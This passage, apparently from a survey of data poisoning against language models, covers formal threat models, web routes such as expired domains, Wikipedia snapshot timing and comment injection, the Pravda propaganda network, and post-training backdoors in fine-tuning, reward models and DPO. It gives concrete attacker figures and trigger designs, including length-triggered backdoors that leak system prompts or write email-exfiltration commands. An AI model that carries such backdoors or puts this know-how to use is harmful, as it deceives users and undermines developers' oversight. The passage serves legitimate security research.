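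The last column of the table starts from a fraction ε rather than a count. Inserted examples enlarge the dataset, so k of them make up k/(n + k) of the result. Setting that equal to ε and solving for k gives εn/(1 − ε), the conversion that *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) uses for insertion. The limit for deletion and substitution is εn. All three limits are rounded down to whole examples. When ε is tiny, the formulas give almost the same number, but the operations can still have different effects. An attacker who inserts 250 documents leaves every honest statement about Halden in place, while one who substitutes 250 might overwrite them all.

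In the same paper, Blanc and colleagues treat deletion as the reverse of insertion, since adding the deleted examples back restores the clean data. Deleting a fraction ε of the data can therefore multiply the share of any remaining material by at most 1/(1 − ε). So an attacker who deletes one document in a million can hardly change what a corpus contains on a common subject, but she could remove everything it contains on a rare one.

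For a single dataset of known size, a count can be converted into a fraction and back. When the size varies, as with the growing corpus described earlier, only one of the two can stay fixed. Gao and colleagues make the budget a function of the dataset's size, which also allows for cases between a fixed count and a fixed fraction. An attacker whose count grows with the square root of the dataset's size could place 10,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million and 100,000 in a corpus of 10 billion. Her fraction would fall tenfold while her count rose tenfold. What they can prove about a learner depends on whether the budget grows more slowly than the dataset.

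### Which examples the attacker may change, and what she sees first

The oldest standard definition is Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. The attacker picks a distribution E of bad examples. Each training example then comes from E with probability ε and from the honest distribution D otherwise, so the dataset is a random sample from

(1 − ε)D + εE.

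Strictly speaking, this is a set of permitted distributions rather than datasets. The attacker commits to E before anyone draws the sample, and the number of bad examples varies by chance.

Valiant's malicious-error model, from 1985, lets the attacker react to the data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which the challenger draws the examples one at a time and tosses a biased coin for each. With probability ε, the attacker may overwrite the example with anything she likes. The permitted datasets are those that match S at every position she may not overwrite. When she overwrites an example, she knows the earlier ones but not the later ones, so *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) classes her as partially adaptive. In a stronger variant, she sees all of S and all the positions she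 may overwrite before she writes anything.

Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz defined in 2002, the attacker also chooses which examples to overwrite, after seeing all of S. In the usual definition, the number she may overwrite is random, with the same distribution as under malicious errors. A fixed-rate version sets this number at εn, rounded down, which is the substitution budget in the table.

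Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of which mention Halden, and each attacker may overwrite 250. The nasty attacker can replace every document about Halden. The malicious attacker overwrites 250 documents chosen at random, and the expected number of Halden documents among them is 250 × 250/100,000,000, or about 0.0006. She can add false claims but cannot remove the honest reports. This is why the 2025 paper describes malicious errors as additive, even though the attacker overwrites examples.

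A random count also fits web poisoning because the attacker doesn't control how many of the posted comments reach the corpus. Suppose the kettle attacker posts 500 comments and each has an even chance of reaching it. On average 250 will arrive, with a standard deviation of about 11. That standard deviation is correct only if the comments survive or fail independently, which they don't if a moderator who notices one deletes them all.

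Seeing the data before tampering with it can make an attacker much more powerful, even on a small budget. Blanc and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with an algorithm that counts the heads in a long series of fair coin tosses and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. An attacker who can only bias the coin slightly before the tosses has almost no effect on how often the algorithm accepts. If she sees the tosses and can alter a small fraction of them, she can decide the outcome every time. Someone who posts comments on the web is closer to the first attacker, since she writes without seeing the rest of the corpus.

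A budget can also limit what the new examples contain. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, study an attacker who may only insert correctly labelled examples, either at most t of them or as many as she likes. These examples can still cause errors. In one case, the examples are points on a line between 0 and 1, the true label is "negative" everywhere, and the learner labels the widest gap between known points "positive". The attacker can make it misjudge a particular point by adding true negatives to all the other gaps until the gap around that point is the widest. A learner that labels a point "positive" only if it lies between known positives would not make this mistake.

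Clean-label limits are hard to apply to text because the "label" in pretraining is the next token, and whatever an author wrote next is correct by definition. The limit would have to require that inserted documents be true, and checking that requires a judge, as φ does. An attacker who kept to this limit could still mislead readers and models by choosing which true documents to insert, for example by posting only genuine reports of faulty Halden kettles.

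None of these limits specifies where the damage has to appear. Learning theorists often measure a model's error averaged over all test questions. If one question in a million concerns Halden, answering all of those questions falsely raises the average error by at most one in a million. In instance-targeted poisoning, success is instead measured on a single test example that the attacker knows in advance. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017), the attacker can read that example but cannot change it, unlike someone who plants a backdoor and later adds the trigger to an input.

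Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, write this attack as a game of five steps. The attacker chooses a distribution of examples. The challenger draws a training set and one test example from it. The attacker sees both and changes up to a fraction ε of the training set. The learner trains on the result, and the attacker wins if the learner gets the test example wrong. From the attacker's probability of winning, Chornomaz and colleagues subtract the lowest error that any rule in a given class could achieve on clean data, much as Villa and colleagues subtract the ordinary failure rate.

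This game has an explicit budget, a randomly chosen question and a known correct answer. But it gives the attacker far more knowledge than most outsiders have, because she sees the exact question and every training example before she acts. The kettle attacker knows only the subject. In their default setting, Gao and colleagues also let the attacker's choice depend on the learner's random choices, which for a language model would include the starting weights and the order of the documents. An outsider is closer to what they call a weak attacker, who does not know those random choices.

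### An attacker with 250 documents

These definitions let us repair the larger game for a particular attacker. Suppose she may insert 250 documents into round 1 and touch nothing else. This number is realistic because researchers have planted backdoors with that many documents. Her goal is the false claim about Halden kettles. Training has three rounds: pretraining on 100 million documents, supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 prompt-and-answer pairs, and preference training. Only the flag inject_learn₁ is on.

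1. The challenger selects the 100 million clean documents. The attacker does not see the selection.
2. She submits a set P of at most 250 documents, each no longer than 1,000 tokens. Copies count separately. The challenger adds P to the clean corpus and trains on the result.
3. The challenger carries out rounds 2 and 3 on clean data.
4. The attacker gets neither the finished weights nor query access. The challenger draws a question about Halden kettles at random from a fixed pool of customers' questions and leaves the context empty.
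5. The model answers once, at the developer's default settings.
6. The attacker wins if a judge finds that the answer asserts a fire risk.

Step 2 sets the budget, so ψ is no longer needed for that. The limit on length matters because learning theory counts all examples equally, while one web document can be a thousand times longer than another. P accounts for about 2.5 of every million documents in the corpus and contains at most 250,000 tokens. In step 4, the attacker no longer chooses the prompt, and step 6 replaces φ with a narrower question that a judge can answer.

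Suppose the claim of a fire risk appears in 1 percent of these answers from honestly trained models and in 54 percent from models trained with P. The attacker's advantage is then 0.53. Repeating the game with questions about another kettle maker would show whether the claim appears only in answers about Halden.

The probability of winning is an average over everything that varies, including the training run. If three runs in five produce models that make the claim in 90 percent of their answers, and the other two produce models that never make it, the average is 54 percent, the same as if every model made the claim in 54 percent of its answers. A tester with one model can measure how often that model makes the claim, but not how often models from other training runs would. Few developers could find out by repeating a run like Olmo 3's, whose base-model training took 47 days.

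The result for one set of documents also doesn't settle whether the system is secure, because the definition covers every efficient attacker and so every set of 250 documents that such an attacker could find. If one set gives an advantage of 0.53, the best attacker's advantage is at least that, but if it gives an advantage of zero, a better-written set might still succeed. Experiments can show that a system is vulnerable to a stated attacker, but only a proof can rule out all the attacks within that attacker's budget.

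If inject_learn₂ is also on, the attacker can insert 250 pairs into the fine-tuning data. Only step 3 changes, but the new pairs make up 1.2 percent of the fine-tuning set, almost 5,000 times her share of the pretraining documents. Whatever she planted previously had to survive two rounds of clean training, and now only preference training is clean. The threat model also has to specify whether the limit of 250 applies to pretraining and fine-tuning separately or together.

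The answer would be different if her budget were a fraction of the dataset. At 2.5 examples per million in every round, she could still insert 250 documents into pretraining, but she could not change any of the 20,000 pairs, because the same fraction of them is only 0.05 of a pair. Chornomaz and colleagues point out that a budget set as a fraction ε allows no changes when the dataset has fewer than 1/ε examples.

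Turning on see_model₁ instead of inject_learn₂ would change nothing in the repaired game, because the attacker would see the base model only after she had submitted her documents and had no moves left. In the original game, she could still use what she learned to choose the final prompt. With both flags on, she could fine-tune copies of the base model on different sets of 250 pairs and submit the set that worked best.

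## Web data: how an outsider's text gets into a pretraining corpus

In the game with 250 documents, the challenger adds the attacker's text to the corpus. A real outsider instead needs a crawler to visit the right page while her text is on it, and the text then has to pass through extraction and filtering. The inclusion probability is the chance that text placed on the web ends up in the final training corpus. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, observed that a large body of work assumed an attacker who could already modify the training data, and asked how she would gain that ability.

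### Expired domains and timed edits

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because copyright, privacy and storage costs deter maintainers from distributing the images. Each user downloads the images separately. If a website's owner lets its domain expire, anyone can buy it and choose what later users download from its addresses. The buyer cannot change the captions or add addresses to the list.

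The earlier figure of 60 dollars for LAION-400M comes from Carlini and colleagues. At 2023 prices, that sum would have given a buyer control of at least 0.01 percent of the images in every dataset they priced. Older lists had more expired domains, but even a new one had some. COYO-700M, a list of about 750 million images, took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release a buyer with 1,000 dollars could have gained control of 0.1 percent of its images.

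To find out whether anyone still downloaded such lists, the team bought six expired domains per dataset, answered requests for pictures with an error message, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also looked for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures, but found only one squatter, who served advertisements.

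They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with captions. For each target they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the list. For 60 percent of the targets, the model gave the chosen picture the wrong label. In a second version of the attack, the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged 90 percent of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe.

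The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool can check them. The check is optional, and it discards a lot of data because websites also resize and re-encode pictures for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three newer datasets were released without hashes. When reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked them.

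Buying a domain does not alter text that Common Crawl has already archived, since the archive holds the text itself. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots twice a month, which attackers can exploit. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. The program worked through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. From the accuracy of these predictions and the speed of past corrections, they estimated that a well-timed attacker could have got edits into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. Across other languages, the estimates ran from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

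These figures estimate what an attacker could have changed, since the team made no edits. The team expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these estimates. They proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while moderators correct it. By their figures, editors undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia changed its procedure.

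### From a comment box to the corpus

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, where an outsider cannot buy the domain or predict the crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who posts comments on such sites. She resembles the kettle attacker but automates the posting and can first test her text on published filtering tools.

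For a route v, such as comments, and a data pipeline S, Graf and colleagues split the inclusion probability into three factors:

P(include | v, S) = P(injectable | v, S) × P(captured | injectable, v, S) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable, v, S).

The first factor is the chance that the attacker can place text on a page. The second is the chance that the crawler and the extraction software save her text. The third is the chance that the page passes the developer's filters.

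For the first factor they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of December 2025 and found comments on 3.4 percent. To avoid harming real sites, they measured the other two on saved copies, where they replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They extracted the text with the tool used for Dolma 3, and 71.9 percent of the planted comments came through. They then applied Dolma 3's filters, which passed 5.5 percent of those pages. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The product is

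0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent without explaining the difference, but the measurements support the lower figure.

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus therefore has to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages. Most attempts fail immediately because the page has no comments.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
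|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

An attacker who looks for comment sections before posting needs only about 6,500 of them. If all 500 of the kettle attacker's comments stayed online and a crawler reached them all, about 20 would end up in a corpus built like Dolma 3 (500 × 0.719 × 0.055), far fewer than the 250 assumed earlier for illustration.

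Even 20 may be too many. The 3.4 percent figure includes pages that show comments but don't let a stranger post one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23 percent, let people post without an account. If the same share held for the main sample and the attacker opened no accounts, she would have to try roughly 840,000 pages instead of 190,000. The simulation also omits moderators and spam filters. Graf and colleagues did post real comments through WordPress, the most common platform, but on their own machines and with default settings that allow anonymous posting.

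The filters assess whole pages, so a comment's chance of passing depends mainly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but survival did not improve significantly. Choosing better pages would probably help more. For example, the language filter removes about 60 percent of the pages that reach it, and an attacker can avoid most of that loss by posting only on English pages.

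Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of the documents in Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section, which is a very different task from placing 250 documents.

### Why advertisements fail, and what rewriting removes

Common Crawl saves pages without running their code, so it misses advertisements that load only when a browser runs that code. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Almost 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders. Advertisements would otherwise look like a better route than comments, since anyone with money can put text on thousands of sites through an advertising network.

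They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that does run the code. About three quarters of the slots now held an advertisement inside a separate frame, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, all of it either generated by an advertising platform or stray code. Graf and colleagues studied only advertisements that networks place automatically, so the result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers put directly into the page.

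Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested the effect of this step by planting four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters and asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. A claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 percent, and word-for-word repetitions of a question in 1.0 percent. Examples that paired a harmful request with a compliant answer kept their harmful content in 70 percent of cases, but kept the trigger string in only 6.7 percent.

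Rewriting would therefore break most backdoors that depend on an odd string. It protects much less against the kettle attacker, because a good paraphrase of "Halden kettles catch fire" keeps the claim and would probably keep the company name, which is her trigger.

### Whether 250 comments would be enough

The figure of 190,000 pages combines two results that may not be compatible. The 250 documents come from an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which each poisoned document contained a trigger and a long run of gibberish. Graf and colleagues, however, measured how often short, fluent comments were included.

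At the usual four tokens or so to three words, a comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens. If a gibberish document has 500 tokens of poison and the effect depends on the amount of poisoned text, ten comments match one document, and the attacker has to try 1.9 million pages. If the effect depends on the number of separate documents, 250 comments might be enough. But each comment would share its document with an article and other people's remarks, whereas the experimenters put the poison in documents they designed themselves.

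The payloads also differ. Teaching a model to produce nonsense after a rare string may take fewer examples than changing what it says about a company that other pages also discuss. Graf and colleagues measured the 5.5 percent survival rate with fluent text, so an attacker who posted the nonsense itself could not rely on that rate. Rewriting would remove nearly all of the nonsense.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments of this kind, but even their smallest dose was far larger than 250 comments. It was 0.001 percent of training tokens. Their largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so its smallest dose was 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages, 270,000 of them with comment sections. Automatically posting 270,000 comments is conceivable, but they would be much harder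 to hide from site owners and spam filters than 6,500. The figure of 190,000 attempts is a reasonable estimate of what it takes to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, but nobody has shown that those pages would change a model's opinion of anything.

### The Pravda network

The owner of a website can publish text on it directly, without using a comment box. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin sites unrelated to the newspaper of the same name. It spans 150 domains and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The network copies Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages.

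The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were meant for machines. It called the practice "LLM grooming". The group's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* describes this as mass-producing false stories to manipulate what language models write. That description covers both training data and live web search. A developer can keep the stories out of search results by blocking the sites.

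How quickly a chatbot repeats a planted claim sometimes shows whether the claim came from training or from search. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who invented a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours after he published it. Despite the post's title, they almost certainly found the ranking through search, because training a new model takes far longer than a day.

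The best-known audit of the Pravda network also concerns search, at least in part. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. The Decoder adds that the chatbots identified the disinformation in 48.2 percent of cases. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza (2025) presented this as a finding about training in its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*.

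Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit because NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported the false claim. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, and most of those cast doubt on the claim.

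Almost all the Pravda citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

That argument is persuasive if the attacker wants to change a model's general view of the war in Ukraine, but weaker if the attack is targeted. The kettle attacker wants false answers on one obscure subject and ordinary answers on everything else, the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues count as evidence against grooming. A network can also deliberately exploit a data void by publishing the only articles on a subject. The audit also could not separate the effects of training from those of search, because all four chatbots had access to a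 search engine.

Later audits with newer models have not settled how common the problem is, since their results depend heavily on the questions. The think tank Demos found that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos highlighted false material on credible-looking sites that chatbots find through search. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of 128 answers, on subjects chosen because mainstream coverage was scarce. GDI also describes models that search for and retrieve the articles. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots and found the Pravda network among the sources in two, according to Volný's *Miliony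 zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

### Traces in training data

Evidence about training has to come from the corpus or from a model that cannot search the web. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), offers some of both. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The articles are a tiny share of a single crawl, which covers about 2 billion pages, but they number about 160 times the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiment. It is unknown how many of them pass any developer's filters.

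DFRLab then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without instruction training, by giving it the opening of a known article and letting it continue. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether Pravda had influenced a model. However, the model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 story from the Russian state outlet RT that made a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that story at least 17 times in 2023.

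Common Crawl also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites, loads its articles by running code, so the crawler saved the pages without the articles. The advertisements in Graf and colleagues' test failed for the same reason. Press releases on the Glassbridge sites needed no code, and the model could reproduce one of them almost verbatim. Paid text can evidently reach a training corpus if a publisher places it in the page itself.

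DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is fair if it means that the data contains propaganda. The effect on users is less clear. A model that continues an RT article after seeing its first sentence has memorised the article, but it may still reject the claim when asked about it. A better test of that effect would be to ask the model many ordinary questions about the laboratories with search switched off, and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the article. The text could also have reached Meta through a source other than Common Crawl.

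Propaganda can also enter a corpus indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia's citations and in the notes that X users attach to posts. If a Wikipedia editor repeats a claim from a Pravda site in an article, blocking the Pravda domains will not keep the claim out of the corpus. The developer would have to find it on a site that the filters treat as reliable.

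### Campaigns to poison training data

Leaked documents suggest that at least one Russian contractor set out to influence AI systems. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 documents about the contractor, the Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. A similar proposal for Armenia involved a site that imitated Wikipedia. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents are evidence of intent, but a former US official thought the agency was working through search engines, and the sales proposal may not have used "train" in the technical sense.

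Other campaigns aim to damage the models themselves. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, urges website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data. Futurism, citing a source who spoke to The Register, reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Some artists use Nightshade, a program that alters pictures in ways people barely notice but that cause models to learn the wrong things from them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes these efforts as part of a growing movement but says they probably won't do much to commercial chatbots, because the developers filter their data. It says specialised systems in hospitals or banks are more exposed, because they often rely on narrower datasets and fewer checks.

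Poison Fountain's participants control their own pages, so they avoid the first and largest loss in the comment pipeline. But a page made entirely of poison has no legitimate article around it to help it pass the filters. Obvious nonsense would probably fail, but fluent text with factual errors has a better chance because the filters that Graf and colleagues tested check language, form and apparent quality, not truth. Because the campaign is public, developers can also look for the corrupted pages and remove those they identify before training. Nobody appears to have measured Poison Fountain's effect on any trained model. A general decline in quality would be harder to trace to a campaign than a specific false claim, such as one about kettles.

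## Fine-tuning, preference, reinforcement and synthetic data

An attacker who targets post-training can bypass the crawler and the web filters, but she has to become one of a much smaller number of data suppliers. Each stage also has a different training objective, which determines how a poisoned item changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, she can write the exact words the model learns to produce. In preference training, she may only be able to choose between two answers, and in reinforcement learning she may supply only a question.

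### Supervised fine-tuning

The attacker could be a contractor or volunteer who writes fine-tuning pairs, or someone who uploads a dataset that others later merge into their own. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a paper on defences, warns of poisoning, especially when the data comes from human annotators or open sources.

Fine-tuning minimizes the same loss as pretraining, except that developers usually compute it only on the answer's tokens. In a poisoned prompt-answer pair, the attacker puts the trigger in the prompt and uses the payload as the answer. Training then makes the payload's exact words more probable in the context the attacker chose.

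*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of poisoning at the fine-tuning stage. According to *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), around 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model write negatively, or produce degenerate text, about a chosen entity.

A reader could find the trigger for that attack in the text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the length of the input, which can be an exact length, a range of lengths, or any length above a threshold. The attacker supplies some of the fine-tuning examples and needs to know the data format and roughly how the model splits text into tokens, but has no access to the weights or the training settings. Each poisoned example is ordinary, coherent text of the right length, paired with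 the attacker's answer.

Most of the experiments used classification tasks, such as sorting news articles into four topics. By default, Wen and colleagues mixed 300 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones. All three kinds of trigger succeeded on more than 96 percent of inputs of the right length, in models from four families. Accuracy on other news articles hardly changed, but it fell by about 5.6 percentage points on a harder test of general knowledge.

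With only 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was still 91 percent. Some of that success did not come from the attack, because a clean model already gave the attacker's label to 25 percent of the inputs. Wen and colleagues do not report a sampling rule, though that matters less when the model only has to pick one of a few labels. If the clean set kept its default size, the 90 examples made up about 3 percent of the data. In a set of 2.1 million pairs, like the one described earlier, they would make up about 0.004 percent, and the experiment does not show that 90 examples would be enough in a set that large.

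A language model can detect length because it receives information about each token's position. Wen and colleagues tested this on a model whose backdoor had a length threshold of 90 tokens. They gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens but multiplied the position numbers by three, so that neighbouring tokens appeared to be three places apart. The model produced the payload every time. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect, so the backdoor responds to the distances between tokens.

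Inputs a token or two away from the chosen length can also set off the trigger. Correctly labelled data can weaken it. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples of the trigger length, the attack's success rate fell to 78 percent for an exact-length trigger but only to 95 percent for a length threshold.

They also trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15 percent of tests at 60 tokens and in all tests from 67 tokens, including for prompts it had never seen in training. After further fine-tuning on an unrelated task, it still did so about 40 percent of the time. In another test, the payload was a command to email the conversation to the attacker. The model wrote this command, with the conversation's opening copied correctly, in 1 of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 24 of 32 that had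 reached 700. Users trigger this attack just by continuing the conversation, but the email is sent only if the surrounding software lets the model send it.

A defence that deletes odd-looking words lowered the attack's success rate from 100 to 90.5 percent at its most aggressive setting, and only because the deletions made some inputs shorter than the threshold. Wen and colleagues conclude that statistical inspection of the data would be largely ineffective too, but they did not test this. In their classification data, the poisoned examples share a label and a range of lengths, and many are mislabelled. A developer who plotted labels against length, or had someone reread the long examples, might well notice the pattern. Testers can also check a finished model by sending it the same request at different lengths.

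### Preference data and the reward model

Rando and Tramèr study a malicious rater, though chatbot users sometimes supply preference data too. The rater writes a harmful request, adds a secret word, and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as better. Unlike someone who supplies a fine-tuning pair, she cannot write the answers herself.

The reward model r learns from each comparison by lowering the loss

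−log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected)),

where p is the prompt and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A poisoned comparison raises the score of the harmful answer relative to the safe one when the secret word is present. The language model itself changes only in the next stage, when the reward model scores its answers.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the rater by adding the word to prompts in a public Anthropic dataset and swapping the labels. They measured how often the reward model scored the safe answer higher, then used the reward model to train a chat model. The table gives their results for models with 7 billion weights.

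| Poisoned share of comparisons | Reward model prefers safe answer, no trigger | Reward model prefers safe answer, with trigger | Backdoor works in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Poisoning just 212 comparisons, 0.5 percent of the data, lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts to 42.5 percent. Backdooring the chat model took about ten times as many. The backdoor appeared as the poisoning rate rose from 4 to 5 percent, although the reward model's accuracy barely changed between those two rates.

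Accuracy is a poor guide here partly because it counts which answer scores higher and ignores by how much. Reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. At the optimum, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

π₀(y | p) · exp(r(p, y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of triggered prompts and refuses the rest. If one reward model scores the harmful answer 2β higher than the refusal, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer about 7 percent of the time. If another scores it 6β higher, the optimal policy gives it about 80 percent of the time. Both reward models would have the same accuracy on these prompts. Rando and Tramèr found that the scores moved further in the attacker's favour as they added poison.

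A real training run may also stop far short of the optimum, because the model can only be rewarded for answers it writes. If it answers each triggered prompt once, with a 1 percent chance of a harmful answer, 212 triggered prompts would produce about two rewarded harmful answers, and the roughly 2,100 prompts that make up 5 percent of the data would produce about 21. Consistent with this, a second pass through the prompts made the attack work with 3 percent of the data poisoned. Restricting the poison to one topic, murder, also made it work at 3 percent, although that backdoor carried over poorly to other topics.

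The attack also depends on the developer reusing the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear at that stage, so the corrupted part of the reward model would have little effect. Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels. In the Anthropic data, one person both wrote each prompt and ranked the answers. If a second person did the ranking, the attacker would need that person to be an accomplice or careless.

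Reinforcement learning made the backdoor broader. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, with 5 and 10 percent of it poisoned, did not produce harmful answers across unseen topics, but the full procedure did. Rando and Tramèr measured harmfulness on 224 prompts, generating answers by always taking the most probable token and scoring them with a clean reward model. Their results are therefore average scores, which cannot be compared directly with the success rates in *MetaBackdoor*.

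### Preference training without a reward model

Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chat model does not write its own answers during training. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO lowers the loss

−log σ(β [log π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)]),

where π is the model in training. One poisoned pair now acts on the language model itself, so an attacker might seem to need less poison.

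*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO on 22 models. Its attacker has more freedom than a rater because she can rewrite the preferred answer. In one attack, the researchers changed 3 percent of the comparisons so that the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added the question "What do you think?" to the prompt as the trigger. Averaged over the four subjects, poisoned models mentioned the subject more often than models trained on clean data, by 0.7 to 82 percentage points depending on the model.

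Results also varied widely within a single model. In Llama-3-8b, the increase was 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla. But the increase for Tesla was 97 points when the trigger was a conspicuous word, and 7 when it was "please". A developer who tested only one subject and one trigger could conclude either that the model was safe or that the attacker controlled it almost completely.

Most of the effect of poisoning seems to come at higher doses, judging by the line Fu and colleagues fitted for mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8b. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose in a roughly straight line with the poison rate, and took this to mean that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. But if the logarithm is natural, which fits the measured rate at 3 percent poison, their line for Tesla gives mentions in 0.06 percent of answers with no poison, 0.07 percent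 with 0.1 percent poison, 0.25 percent with 1 percent and 4.5 percent with 3 percent.

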